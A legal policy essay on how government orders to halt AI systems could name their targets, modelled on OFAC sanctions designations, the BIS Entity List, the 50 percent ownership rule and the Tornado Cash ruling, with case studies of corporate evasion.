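# Sanctions designations and export entity lists as models for naming the targets of AI suspension orders

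## What an order to suspend AI must name, and how government lists name companies

A halt order is a binding government order to stop training, running or offering an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The US government has issued at least one, a June 2026 directive to the AI developer Anthropic, but Congress has passed no law on who may halt an AI system, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A halt order needs a target clause, which specifies the persons, products and activities that the order binds.

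A drafter deciding which activities to suspend can draw on *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). The paper divides a halt into limits on training, inference (running a trained model) and post-training (tuning a trained model further), and it treats computing power as the main place to intervene. But each chip and each copy of a model has a holder, and the order has to bind that person or company.

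Holders can change quickly. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026) covers a state where a large share of US companies incorporate. It lists fees of at least $109 for a new corporation, at least $214 for a charter amendment, which is how a corporation changes its name, and $259 for a merger. For another $1,000, the Division completes a filing within an hour of receiving it. A company that receives an order in the morning can therefore have a new sister company by noon for about $1,100. Moving customers, staff and a data center takes longer, so these figures show only how fast the names can change.

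US officials who run sanctions and export controls have dealt with such changes for decades. Their lists of named companies, and the rules around those lists, are the closest existing models for a target clause.

### Companies, owners and those who act for them

A legal person is a company or other body that the law treats as able to own property and bear duties. The practical test in *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) is whether the entity can keep a lasting customer relationship with a bank or otherwise own property. The study is a joint work of FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. A branch office is not a separate legal person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes the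 older US export-control standard, under which restrictions on a company applied to its branches, even those trading under another name, but not to legally distinct companies it owned.

Most of the other terms depend on the concept of control. *Definitions of terms* (2011), a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. A parent company controls a subsidiary, either directly or through other companies. Sister companies are subsidiaries of the same parent. "Affiliate" covers all of these relationships, though some rules define it more narrowly, by ownership alone.

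A small invented group shows how the terms fit together:

- The founder, a human being, owns 100 percent of Tarn Holdings.
  - Tarn Holdings owns 100 percent of Tarn Models, which trains an AI system and sells access to it.
  - Tarn Holdings owns 75 percent of Tarn Compute, which runs the data center. Outside investors own the other 25 percent.

Tarn Holdings is the parent of two sister companies, Tarn Models and Tarn Compute. The founder is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the group. A halt order addressed only to Tarn Models would leave the data center with a company the order does not name.

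A company can also have more than one ultimate parent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looks for the "ultimate parent entity", the one that no other entity controls, which in the Tarn group would be the founder. Where two companies each own half the votes in a third, the FTC counts both as ultimate parents. Under that approach, a joint venture between two AI developers would belong to both developers' groups.

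A successor takes over the business or assets of another company. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, succession requires the direct acquisition of the assets that make up a going business, by merger, purchase or other transfer. Buying control of a company does not count unless a transfer of its assets follows. An investor who buys the shares of Tarn Models therefore becomes its new parent, and Tarn Models remains under any order already binding it. A firm that buys the model, contracts and equipment is a successor, because those assets now belong to a different legal person.

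A front company acts for a hidden principal while appearing independent. FATF and the Egmont Group use the term more narrowly, for a fully working business that disguises illicit finance. They distinguish it from a shell company, which has no independent operations, significant assets or employees, and from a shelf company, which has been left dormant since it was incorporated. The principal often hides behind nominees, who hold shares or directorships for someone else. Some nominees are professionals; others are spouses, children or business associates, whom investigators call straw men. Nominees appeared in a large majority of the 106 cases in their study, and shell companies were more common than fronts. All the cases involve criminal money, so the proportions may differ among AI companies.

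A reseller sells another company's product or computing capacity, sometimes under its own brand. It usually does so for ordinary commercial reasons and doesn't need to hide its identity. In *Executive Order 13984* (2021), President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers, which rent out servers over the internet. The order defines a "Reseller Account" as a cloud account for a person who will then offer the service, in whole or in part, to a third party.

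### Five evasive moves

A company that wants to keep a halted system going has five main moves.

1. A new name or a new incorporation. Suppose Tarn Models amends its charter and becomes Fell Systems. It is the same legal person and the order still binds it, but a cloud provider that checks its customers' names against the order finds no match. A fresh incorporation goes further, because the new company falls outside an order that names only the old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security has cited the creation of new foreign companies as a way for listed ones to deceive exporters.

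2. A transfer of the model, the staff and the contracts to a new company. A trained model is a set of files, and copying it is quick. Employees resign from one company and join the other, and customers sign again. The old company can then obey the order to the letter. If the new one licenses the model instead of buying it, or takes over the business piece by piece, it may fall outside the securities regulator's definition of a successor as well.

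3. A reduction of the listed owner's stake. This move defeats orders that extend to whatever a listed party owns. Where the line stands at 50 percent, as it does in US sanctions, the owner sells down to 49 and keeps its influence through contracts, loans or friendly directors.

4. A sale through an independent reseller. Tarn Models stops offering its system, and a distributor that already has a copy carries on. An investigator who studies the ownership chart finds nothing, and the distributor may not know about the order. In the Federal Register text of the 2021 order, President Trump found that foreign resellers of US cloud services make it easier for foreign actors to get access and avoid detection.

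5. Rental of computing power through a front company. A developer under a training ban still needs chips. A data center that would turn Tarn Models away may accept a customer with an unfamiliar name and a plausible line of business, and if it later closes the account, another front can open one elsewhere.

A company can combine these moves. In most of the cases that FATF and the Egmont Group examined, the beneficial owner combined direct ownership, layers of companies and third parties who exercised control on the owner's behalf. Perez describes a similar problem that can arise without bad faith. An agentic AI system acts through software tools and accounts, and many actors share control over it, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. An order to the developer alone can therefore fail even if the developer obeys it.

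### OFAC and BIS

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is the US Treasury office that runs economic sanctions. It dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Its principal list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), holds thousands of names. Designating a person means putting them on a sanctions list. Once a person is designated to the SDN List, US persons must freeze any of that person's property they hold, and they may not deal with that person unless OFAC permits it or an exemption applies. The blocked person keeps title to the property but cannot sell it, withdraw it or otherwise exercise an owner's powers over it. The freeze also covers unlisted companies if blocked persons own half or more of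 them.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of goods, software and technology. BIS began its Entity List in February 1997 to counter nuclear proliferation and later expanded it to cover other national security and foreign policy concerns. According to BIS, the list names foreign persons, including businesses, research institutions, government organizations and individuals. To add a name, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. Exporting, reexporting or transferring the items specified in an entry requires a BIS license if the listed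 party takes part in the transaction.

OFAC freezes property and prohibits dealings, while BIS requires a license for items. A foreign company that is only on the Entity List can still keep money in a US bank and buy things that the EAR do not cover. A person on the SDN List can do neither without OFAC's permission.

Neither a sanctions listing nor an Entity List listing obliges the target to stop work. The duties fall mainly on other people. US citizens and permanent residents must comply with sanctions wherever they live, as must everyone in the United States and US companies, including their foreign branches. OFAC adds that foreigners may not cause US persons to break the rules. The Entity List duty falls on whoever sends the item. A listed foreign developer that lawfully bought its chips before the listing can therefore keep running its model on them. A halt order has to bind the developer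 directly, and it also needs to place duties on suppliers and distributors in case the developer does not comply.

### Four ways to draw the target

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* has exporters begin with five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Apart from geography, these facts suggest that a suspension order could define its target by name, by product or by conduct. Ownership and control tests add a fourth way, which covers recipients that are not themselves listed. The drafter's choice among these determines how much the people who must obey the order have to find out for themselves.

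Identifying targets by name requires the least work from the companies that must comply. A bank or cloud provider compares its customers with a published list, usually by software, and looks into the matches. The software flags strangers who share a listed person's name and misses listed persons who have changed theirs. Listing addresses helps a little. The Bureau of Industry and Security may list an address without a name when several listed parties use it or when officials do not know who is there, and the license duty then covers every entity that uses the address. Most of the work falls to the government, which has to notice each new company and publish its name.

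A test of ownership or control shifts the work of identifying affiliates from the government to those who must comply with the order. A clause that covers "Tarn Holdings and any company of which it owns half or more" applies to a subsidiary that Tarn forms next week, with no new order, but each supplier must find out who owns its customer. When the Bureau of Industry and Security drew up an ownership test in 2025, it conceded that compliance may take more time and resources than searching for listed names, especially when the owner is privately held and little about it is public. Control is harder to establish than a percentage of ownership, because the securities regulator's definition includes power by contract "or otherwise". That wording can cover an owner who sold down to 49 percent, but it leaves an honest supplier guessing about agreements it has never seen. Either test is much easier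 to apply in an order to the developer, which knows its own affiliates, than in an order to its suppliers.

An order can also name a product instead of a company, such as a particular model or a service built on it. Independent resellers then have to stop along with the developer, but everyone bound by the order must be able to recognize the product. Export control handles this through classification. Exporters must find an item's correct place on the Commerce Control List, and a mistake does not excuse a missing license, but the Bureau of Industry and Security must classify the item for an exporter who asks. AI models would be harder to classify. A distributor cannot tell from the label whether a model with a new brand name is the halted one, and even with full information, it is hard to decide whether a further-trained version of the halted model is still the same model. A product clause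 therefore has to specify how much change makes a different model, or provide an office that answers the question quickly.

The last way is to prohibit conduct, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Such a clause binds even companies that officials have never heard of, and a company can't escape it by changing its name or owner. Each developer has to measure its own activity. If the clause also binds data centers, they have to find out what their customers are doing on rented machines, which may mean looking into work the customers regard as secret. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to defining a threshold of computing power, but they think a threshold of dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help, would take significant effort to put into practice.

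Sanctions officials use conduct differently, as a ground for listing. Once OFAC decides that someone has done what a sanctions program forbids and publishes the name, a bank can search for that name without judging the conduct again. An AI regulator could likewise decide which developers have crossed a threshold and give suppliers a list to check, which would be much easier for suppliers than judging conduct themselves. But a developer could use the time between the violation and the listing to set up its next company.

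## How an OFAC designation names a target and freezes its property

On May 29, 2026, OFAC designated the Iranian company Sorena Hushmand Samaneh, its head, several of its staff and the companies that helped it obtain American technology. U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran’s Military* describes how Ali Majd Sepehr, who controlled Sorena, posed as small US businesses to order restricted goods, including network security and encryption equipment, from other small US businesses. He defrauded dozens of them out of millions of dollars. An intermediary, Mohammadali Mansour Darehshiri, paid US shippers to store the goods and send them to Dubai, where he received them with the help of two front companies and arranged their re-export to Iran. An AI developer under a suspension order could try to buy chips in much the same way.

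### The entry, field by field

Sanctions Checklist's *Sorena Hushmand Samaneh Company*, a commercial copy of OFAC's data, gives these details for the company:

| Field | Sorena's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Sorena Hushmand Samaneh Company |
| Also known as | Samaneh Houshmand Sorena; Sorena Smart System Co Ltd; Sorena Technology; the name in Persian script |
| Address | Unit 9, No. 7, Alley 12, South Ghandi Street, Vanak Square, Tehran |
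| Website | The company's own Iranian site |
| National ID number | 10103647730 |
| Registration number | 323911 |
| Program tags | SDGT, IFSR |
| Secondary sanctions risk | Executive Order 13224, section 1(b) |
| Linked to | Ali Majd Sepehr |

The aliases cover variant spellings, an English translation and a short trade name, since a bank might encounter the company under any of them. OFAC grades aliases as strong or weak. OFAC's entry for an Iranian government body, *Center for Innovation and Technology Cooperation*, lists full names such as "Technology Cooperation Office" as strong and the abbreviation "TCO" as weak, because a search for those three letters would flag many unrelated parties. Former and new names go in the same field, so when a listed company renames itself, OFAC only needs to add an alias.

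Registration numbers are more reliable than names, because a company normally keeps its number when it changes its name. They also distinguish companies with similar names. In July 2025, OFAC replaced its entry for Shanghai Winsun, founded in 2002, with one for Shanghai Winson, founded in 2018. The correction, in OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA*, also changed the addresses and the official company code. OFAC appears to have listed the older company when it meant the younger one.

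The program tags show which rules apply. SDGT stands for Specially Designated Global Terrorist, and IFSR refers to the Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations, which concern foreign banks. An entry can also spell out each restriction on a separate line, as OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) does for Matrix LLC, a Russian company also known as Operation Zero. One line freezes its property but exempts imports of goods. Another caps loans from US financial institutions at $10 million in any 12 months. An AI regulator could use this format to state whether an order stops a developer from training a model, running it or selling access to it.

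In a company's entry, "Linked to" identifies the person whose connection to the company justified its listing. The link is recorded only in that direction, so Sorena's entry names Sepehr but not the Dubai fronts, which have their own entries.

None of these fields would have helped the American vendors much. Sepehr approached them under the names of real US businesses, using lookalike internet domains he had created. A vendor who checked the buyer's name against the SDN List would have found no match, because the real business had done nothing wrong. The vendor needed to check whether the person placing the order worked for that business.

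### How OFAC adds fronts and helpers

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an executive order that sets criteria for designation, and OFAC decides which people and companies meet them. OFAC gives no warning, because a target could empty its accounts within minutes.

OFAC designated the Sorena network under Executive Order 13224, which President Bush signed in September 2001 against terrorists and their supporters. Few of the people in the network had any direct contact with a terrorist group. OFAC reached them through a chain of relationships:

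- The Qods Force, a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which the State Department designated in 2007
  - Iran's defense ministry, which supported the Qods Force
    - SAAFTA, a company that the ministry controls
    - Sepehr, who supported the ministry
      - Sorena, which Sepehr controls
        - Roudabeh Sarmadi, who chairs Sorena's board
        - Four sales managers, who act for Sorena
      - Darehshiri, who supported Sepehr
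        - Green Light Computer, a Dubai company that Darehshiri controls
      - Saeid Zahedi and the Dubai company Al Kawther Neon, which both supported Sepehr

The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives the exact criteria. The first covers anyone whom a blocked person owns, controls or directs, and anyone who has "acted or purported to act for or on behalf of" a blocked person, directly or indirectly. Any one of these relationships is enough, so the criterion covers both Green Light, which Darehshiri founded and controls, and a sales manager who may own no shares in Sorena. Treasury did not need an ownership percentage for any company in the network and published none.

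The second criterion, material assistance, covers anyone who has given a blocked person financial, material or technological support, or goods or services. Zahedi, who lives in Italy, used a US financial account to pay for registering internet domains, including the ones Sepehr used to impersonate American firms. OFAC could list him for that payment without showing that Sepehr controlled him. A third criterion covers a blocked company's leaders and officials, such as Sarmadi.

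Each new listing can support the next one. Once OFAC had listed Darehshiri for helping Sepehr, it could list Green Light for its connection to Darehshiri, four links away from the Qods Force. An AI regulator with similar criteria could list a distributor that kept selling a halted model, or a data center that rented machines to the developer's front company. But the assistance criterion does not require the helper to know whom they are helping, so the regulator could also list an ordinary cloud provider because a customer had lied to it. To avoid that, a drafter could require that the helper knew whom they were helping, or refused to stop after a warning.

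These criteria make it easy to add a front company once officials have found it, but they do not stop anyone from creating one. The Aeza Group, a Russian company that rents servers to cybercriminals, shows how much time can pass between a front company's creation and its designation. On July 1, 2025, OFAC designated Aeza, four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British company that leased internet addresses to criminals on Aeza's behalf. According to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza wholly owned both subsidiaries. OFAC designated the British company under the same criterion as the subsidiaries, though Treasury gave no ownership figure for it.

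Two days later, someone set up another British company, Hypercore, according to the founding date in *Hypercore Ltd*, a compilation of public sanctions data. On July 20, the security firm Silent Push detected blocks of internet addresses moving from Aeza's network to Hypercore's. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza on November 19, according to Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers*. Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* reports that OFAC also listed Aeza's new director and a man who had created front companies and payment channels for it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two sister companies, in Serbia and Uzbekistan, were listed as well. Hypercore therefore stayed off the list for four months after Silent Push detected the move,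 long enough for an AI developer to finish a large training run.

Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra (PKGB), an Iranian buyer of drone parts, has done this for years. OFAC designated PKGB in 2019 and a group of its Hong Kong suppliers in February 2024. PKGB then turned to new Hong Kong companies, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Covert Iranian UAV Procurement Network*. Some of the fronts already on the list also kept operating by naming an unlisted company as the buyer of the parts. OFAC listed three of the new companies for supporting PKGB, again without having to show who owned them.

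### What blocking reaches

Blocking applies to all of a listed person's "property and interests in property" that are in the United States or that a US person holds or controls. An interest can be much less than ownership. OFAC's regulations count contracts, services, debts and future claims as property, so the freeze covers a half-delivered order as well as a bank balance. Whoever holds the property must report it to OFAC.

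The ban on dealings covers funds, goods and services, whether a US person provides or receives them. If OFAC listed a foreign AI developer, its American cloud provider would have to close the account, and its American customers would have to stop buying access to its model.

The ban extends to services "for the benefit of" a blocked person, so it can reach some fronts that are not yet on the list. If an American data center had rented machines to Hypercore in August 2025 and Aeza had been the real user, the data center would have been serving Aeza. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, so a company can owe one even if it didn't know whom it was dealing with. When OFAC sets the penalty, it considers what the company knew and how good its checks were. Strict liability gives suppliers a reason to look beyond the name on an account, but also to turn away honest customers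 they can't easily investigate.

Three further prohibitions apply to people who try to get around the freeze:

- Nobody may engage in conduct that evades the sanctions. A sale on paper that leaves the old owner in charge is one example, and OFAC issued an advisory on such sham transactions in March 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Guidance* notes.
- A foreigner may not cause a US person to violate sanctions, even if the US person has no idea that it is happening. This puts responsibility on someone who deceives an American supplier, as Sepehr did.
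- A foreigner may not conspire to cause a violation. The agreement is itself an offense, so officials can act before the goods have left the warehouse.

A halt order would need all three. Otherwise, a developer's former employees, its investors and a friendly distributor abroad could arrange to keep the model running without the developer itself doing anything.

The United States may have no way to arrest people who stay in Tehran or St. Petersburg or to collect fines from them, so OFAC relies partly on secondary sanctions, which are penalties for foreigners who deal with a listed person. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for someone in the Sorena network may lose its accounts at US banks. In October 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, OFAC warned foreign banks still dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks that it could target them at any time without notice. Treasury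 also offers rewards to whistleblowers whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The threat of similar penalties could work against foreign hosts of a halted model if they need American banks, chips or customers.

### Wind-down licenses and delisting

A freeze takes effect immediately and can trap people who had ordinary business with the target. OFAC can soften it with a general license, which permits a type of transaction for anyone who meets the terms, or with a specific license for one applicant. *Counter Terrorism Designations; Counter Narcotics Designations; Cuba Designations; Belarus-related Designation Removal* (2026) records a general license that OFAC issued in July 2026 for winding down transactions that involve CEIBA Investments Limited. A separate license covers certain dealings in CEIBA's debt and shares, and in derivatives based on them.

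Customers of a halted AI system would need something similar. A hospital that has built its records software on a model can't replace that model overnight. In sanctions, a few more weeks of payments to a listed company usually do limited harm, but if officials have halted a model because running it is dangerous, a wind-down period prolongs the danger. The license could let the developer return customers' data, pay refunds and secure its model files, but allow continued use of the model only for named critical services.

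Listed persons can petition OFAC for removal. They may argue that OFAC had no sufficient basis for the designation or that circumstances have changed, and OFAC's regulations allow them to propose remedies such as a corporate reorganization or the resignation of certain officers. A restructuring that would count as evasion if hidden can therefore lead to removal if the company discloses it and OFAC is satisfied. OFAC unblocked Soltech Industry on January 30, 2026, and the removal notice (Federal Register, 2026) identifies the company in as much detail as a listing would, with six aliases, two addresses and a company number. Banks need those details to release the right company's money.

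Treasury says the purpose of sanctions is to change behavior, not to punish. A halt order could apply the same principle by stating what a developer must show before it may resume.

### Tornado Cash and the listing of software

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer. It pools deposits from many users and lets each withdraw the money to a new address, which hides the connection between sender and recipient. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. In August 2022, OFAC designated Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers and other criminals had laundered money through it. The entry listed the smart contracts' blockchain addresses, much as Sorena's entry lists an office in Tehran. OFAC replaced the designation with a revised one that November.

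Six Tornado Cash users sued, arguing that OFAC may block only property and that some of the software was nobody's property. In *Van Loon v. Dept. of Treasury* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the government. The court treated Tornado Cash as an entity made up of its founders, developers and the organization that governed it, and compared the smart contracts to a standing offer that anyone could accept.

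The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. Willett (2024), writing for a three-judge panel, began with the President's power under IEEPA to freeze the assets of foreign actors who threaten national security. The case depended on the difference between mutable smart contracts, which someone can still change, and immutable ones, which "cannot be altered or removed from the blockchain," as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash had given up their power to alter the contracts in dispute.

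The court reasoned that property must be ownable and that an owner can keep other people out. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) stresses that nobody could exclude others from Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts, and 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) notes that this was true even of the programmers who had written the code. OFAC replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court found that an immutable smart contract was neither, since a contract needs at least two parties and the code was a tool that people used, not a service that someone performed for them. OFAC had therefore exceeded its authority under the statute, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues summarize the result in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*.

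On March 21, 2025, OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List, including the parts the ruling had not affected. Treasury cited the novel legal and policy questions the case had raised. Roman Semenov, a founder whom OFAC had designated separately in 2023, stayed on the list. The ruling did not help him because he is a person with property of his own.

An order that named an AI model and no owner would raise some of the same questions. They are easy to answer for a model that one company keeps on its own servers. The company can change the files, delete them and refuse access to anyone, so the model resembles a mutable smart contract and a court would probably treat it as property. The questions are harder for a model whose developer has published the files for anyone to download. The developer can't recall the copies or stop strangers from using them, which is close to the position of the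 Tornado Cash programmers. But each copy sits on a machine whose owner can delete it, which nobody can do with code on a blockchain.

An order against a published model can therefore bind people even if it cannot name them. It could prohibit anyone within the country's jurisdiction from running the model, whoever owns it. *Van Loon* would not prevent such an order under a new law, because the court was interpreting the word "property" in IEEPA, and Congress could authorize a ban on conduct without using that word. The ban might still face First Amendment challenges. A freeze under IEEPA, by contrast, requires an owner whose property OFAC can freeze.

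### Why IEEPA is a poor basis for halting a domestic developer

IEEPA can be used only in an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. It also allows the government to block only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Officials who concluded that an American company's model was dangerous in itself would have trouble meeting either condition.

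A federal appeals court has read the second condition broadly. In 2002, it let OFAC freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in property that legally belonged to a US corporation. The government could likewise point to a large AI developer's foreign investors and customers. But the charity was suspected of funding terrorism abroad. Minority shareholders in Singapore or subscribers in Germany would be a much weaker connection, and they would not make the threat itself foreign.

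IEEPA also contains an exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, that bars the President from using the act to regulate or prohibit the import or export of informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could have used IEEPA for its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. It finds IEEPA an even weaker legal basis than the export-control law the Commerce Department chose, whose application to model access is disputed. A company that sued over the directive has argued that Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs are informational materials.

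That argument has some force for text a model has already written, and perhaps for published model files. It is weaker for a chatbot's future answers, because OFAC's exemption covers material that already exists, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks. The exemption also has little bearing on a training run inside the United States, which exports nothing. It matters most for service to customers abroad, who give the government its best claim to a foreign interest but also receive the information that the exemption most plausibly protects.

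Even if a court accepted the use of IEEPA, a freeze would be the wrong remedy for an American developer. The developer's employees and suppliers are mostly US persons, who could not work for it or sell to it without a license. A freeze would probably stop the model, but also the payroll, the electricity contract and the work of the security staff who protect the model files from theft.

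## The OFAC 50 percent rule: reaching companies that no list names

When OFAC designated the Russian hosting company Aeza in July 2025, it also listed two Russian subsidiaries that Aeza wholly owned. American companies would have had to freeze the subsidiaries' property even if OFAC had never named them. Under the 50 percent rule, a company is blocked without notice or a new listing if blocked persons own half of it or more.

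### The rule and its arithmetic

The rule is OFAC's reading of the phrase "property and interests in property". *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property*, which OFAC posted in February 2008, treats a blocked person as having an interest in everything a company owns if that person owns at least half of the company, directly or indirectly. Blocking the owner therefore also freezes the company's bank accounts and contracts.

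Under the 2008 version of the rule, OFAC considered each owner's stake separately. As Export Law Blog's *Music of My Hartwall Arena* (2014) explains, listed persons could together own all of a company without blocking it, as long as none of them held half. Three listed partners who each owned a third of a company could have kept doing business with Americans through it. OFAC closed this gap in August 2014 with its *Publication of Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), which adds together the stakes of all blocked owners.

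Someone checking a customer under the current rule can work through the ownership chart in four steps:

1. Mark everyone in the chart who is on the SDN List.
2. For each company, add up the percentages that marked persons own.
3. If the total is 50 or more, mark the company too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new company qualifies.

OFAC works through several structures of this kind in its FAQs. The table shows five of them and adds a case with a direct stake of 49 percent. X and Y are listed persons, and A, B and C are unlisted companies.

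| Who owns what | Listed persons' economic share of C | Is C blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y each own 25 percent of C | 50 percent | Yes |
| X owns 50 percent of A, which owns 50 percent of C | 25 percent | Yes |
| X owns 50 percent of A and 50 percent of B, which each own 25 percent of C | 25 percent | Yes |
| X owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, which each own 50 percent of C | 25 percent | No |
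| X owns 50 percent of A and 25 percent of B, which each own 25 percent of C | 18.75 percent | No |
| X owns 49 percent of C | 49 percent | No |

An economic share of 25 percent can lead to either result because OFAC counts a blocked company's holdings in full and ignores an unblocked company's holdings, rather than multiplying percentages down the chain. If X owns half of A, A is blocked and its entire stake in C counts. If X instead owns a quarter each of A and B, neither is blocked, and OFAC treats X as owning none of C.

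The difference grows with the length of the chain. Suppose X owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, and so on. X's economic share of the nth company is 0.5^n, or about 3 percent of the fifth company and 0.1 percent of the tenth. Both companies are blocked, while a company in which X directly owns 49 percent is not. The rule roughly measures X's voting power, and does so better than it measures X's share of the profits, because nobody can outvote an owner who holds half the votes at every level.

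For the same reason, one sale near the top of an ownership chart can unblock every company below it. If the founder of the invented Tarn group were listed and sold 51 percent of Tarn Holdings to genuine outsiders, Tarn Holdings would no longer be blocked. Neither would Tarn Models or Tarn Compute, even though Tarn Holdings would own as much of them as before. A lower threshold would make the founder sell more, but the founder could still sell just enough to get under it. Congress chose 20 percent for foreign ownership in the TikTok law, while BIS copied OFAC's 50 percent for its own ownership rule in 2025.

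### Subsidiaries, parents and sister companies

The rule applies downward, from a listed owner to the companies it owns. Tarn Models and Tarn Compute would also be blocked if OFAC listed Tarn Holdings, which owns 100 percent of one and 75 percent of the other. The founder would not be blocked, because the rule does not apply upward.

If OFAC listed only Tarn Models, the rule would cover no other company. Tarn Models owns no part of its parent or its sister company, so Americans could keep selling chips to Tarn Compute as long as the chips were not really for Tarn Models. A halt order that relied on the 50 percent rule would therefore have to name the parent to reach the data center.

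The rule also depends on ownership, not control. A developer is not automatically blocked because a listed founder holds 10 percent of its shares and most of its votes, or runs it as chief executive with no shares. OFAC's revised guidance advises caution with companies that listed persons control by means other than ownership, and OFAC may designate such a company later. Until then, Americans may deal with the company but not with the listed person, so they should not, for example, enter a contract that the listed person signs for the company. Under a few programs, control can be enough to block a company. OFAC gave those on Cuba and Sudan as examples in 2014.

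Even an ownership percentage can be expensive to find. FreightWaves' *OFAC's '50% rule' challenges compliance* describes two settlements under the rule. In 2016, Barclays agreed to pay $2.48 million over 159 transactions for corporate customers of its Zimbabwean bank, each at least half owned by a listed person. In 2018, Cobham Holdings paid $87,507 because a former subsidiary had indirectly exported parts for air traffic control radar to a company that a listed person owned. Exporters told FreightWaves that they buy ownership data from commercial services, and a compliance consultant warned that checking every international transaction this way could cost too much. Clif Burns, a sanctions lawyer, thought OFAC should simply list the companies it wanted to sanction.

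### Hartwall Arena

In the spring of 2014, pop concerts in Helsinki exposed the weakness of the 2008 rule. Justin Timberlake, Miley Cyrus and other American performers were booked to play Hartwall Arena, which the Russian businessmen Gennady Timchenko and brothers Boris and Arkady Rotenberg had bought the year before. The United States listed all three men after Russia annexed Crimea. A concert is a service, and the promoter, Live Nation, is American. In April, according to The Moscow Times' *Cyrus, Timberlake Concerts to Go Ahead Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2014), Live Nation said US officials had indicated that the shows could proceed.

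Nobody outside could be sure why. A Live Nation official told Burns, who wrote for Export Law Blog, that the three men's company had only a minority interest in the venue, but did not respond when he asked for evidence. A presentation by Boris's son Roman, who chaired the arena, showed a company called Arena Events as the arena's owner. Timchenko held half of Arena Events through a Luxembourg company, and the Rotenberg family held the other half through a Finnish firm, Långvik Capital. Burns noted that if Timchenko really owned exactly 50 percent, the arena was blocked even under the 2008 rule. He also bought Arena Events' records from the Finnish Trade Register, but they did not show who owned its shares.

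In May, Roman Rotenberg gave Schreck a third version, writing that Arena Events held 45 percent of the arena's shares and several hundred others held the rest (Schreck, 2014, *Sanctions Leave U.S. Companies Jittery Over Murky Russian Business Ties*). The arena was a well-known building in a country with public company records, and its chairman answered questions, yet outsiders could not establish a single percentage.

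After OFAC's change in August, the three men's stakes counted together. *Sanctioned Russian Billionaires Sell Finnish Hockey Team* (The Moscow Times, 2014) reports that both brothers sold their shares in October to Roman, who was not on the list, leaving him with 50.5 percent of Arena Events and Timchenko with 49.5. FreightWaves reports that only one brother sold, but it also says the sale took the listed owners below half. Roman told a Finnish newspaper that the family had planned the transfer for some time and that sanctions had delayed it. That may be true, but the rule did not require anyone to establish the reason for the sale.

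OFAC responded on July 30, 2015, by listing Roman Rotenberg for acting, or purporting to act, on behalf of his father, and Långvik Capital because Roman owned or controlled it (OFAC, *Sanctions Actions Pursuant to Executive Orders 13660, 13661, 13662, and 13685*, 2015). Listed persons again held all of Arena Events, after the transfer had kept their share below half for more than nine months. Lehto reported for Reuters in November 2024 that the arena had been closed since 2022 because of sanctions on its Russian investors, who sold it only after the city of Helsinki began to expropriate it.

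### What a sale does not undo

If listed owners genuinely sell enough of a company to bring their combined stake below 50 percent, OFAC no longer treats the company as automatically blocked. The sale must take place entirely outside US jurisdiction and involve no US persons, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in its account of OFAC's guidance.

Reducing a listed person's stake below 50 percent does not release property that Americans have already frozen. Suppose a listed man owns 60 percent of a foreign AI developer, which keeps $10 million in a New York bank and its model files on an American company's servers. He sells 15 percent of the developer abroad, to an unrelated buyer at a fair price, and keeps 45 percent. An American supplier may now sign a new contract with the developer, but the bank and the hosting company must keep the money and the files frozen until OFAC issues a license or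 removes the man from the list.

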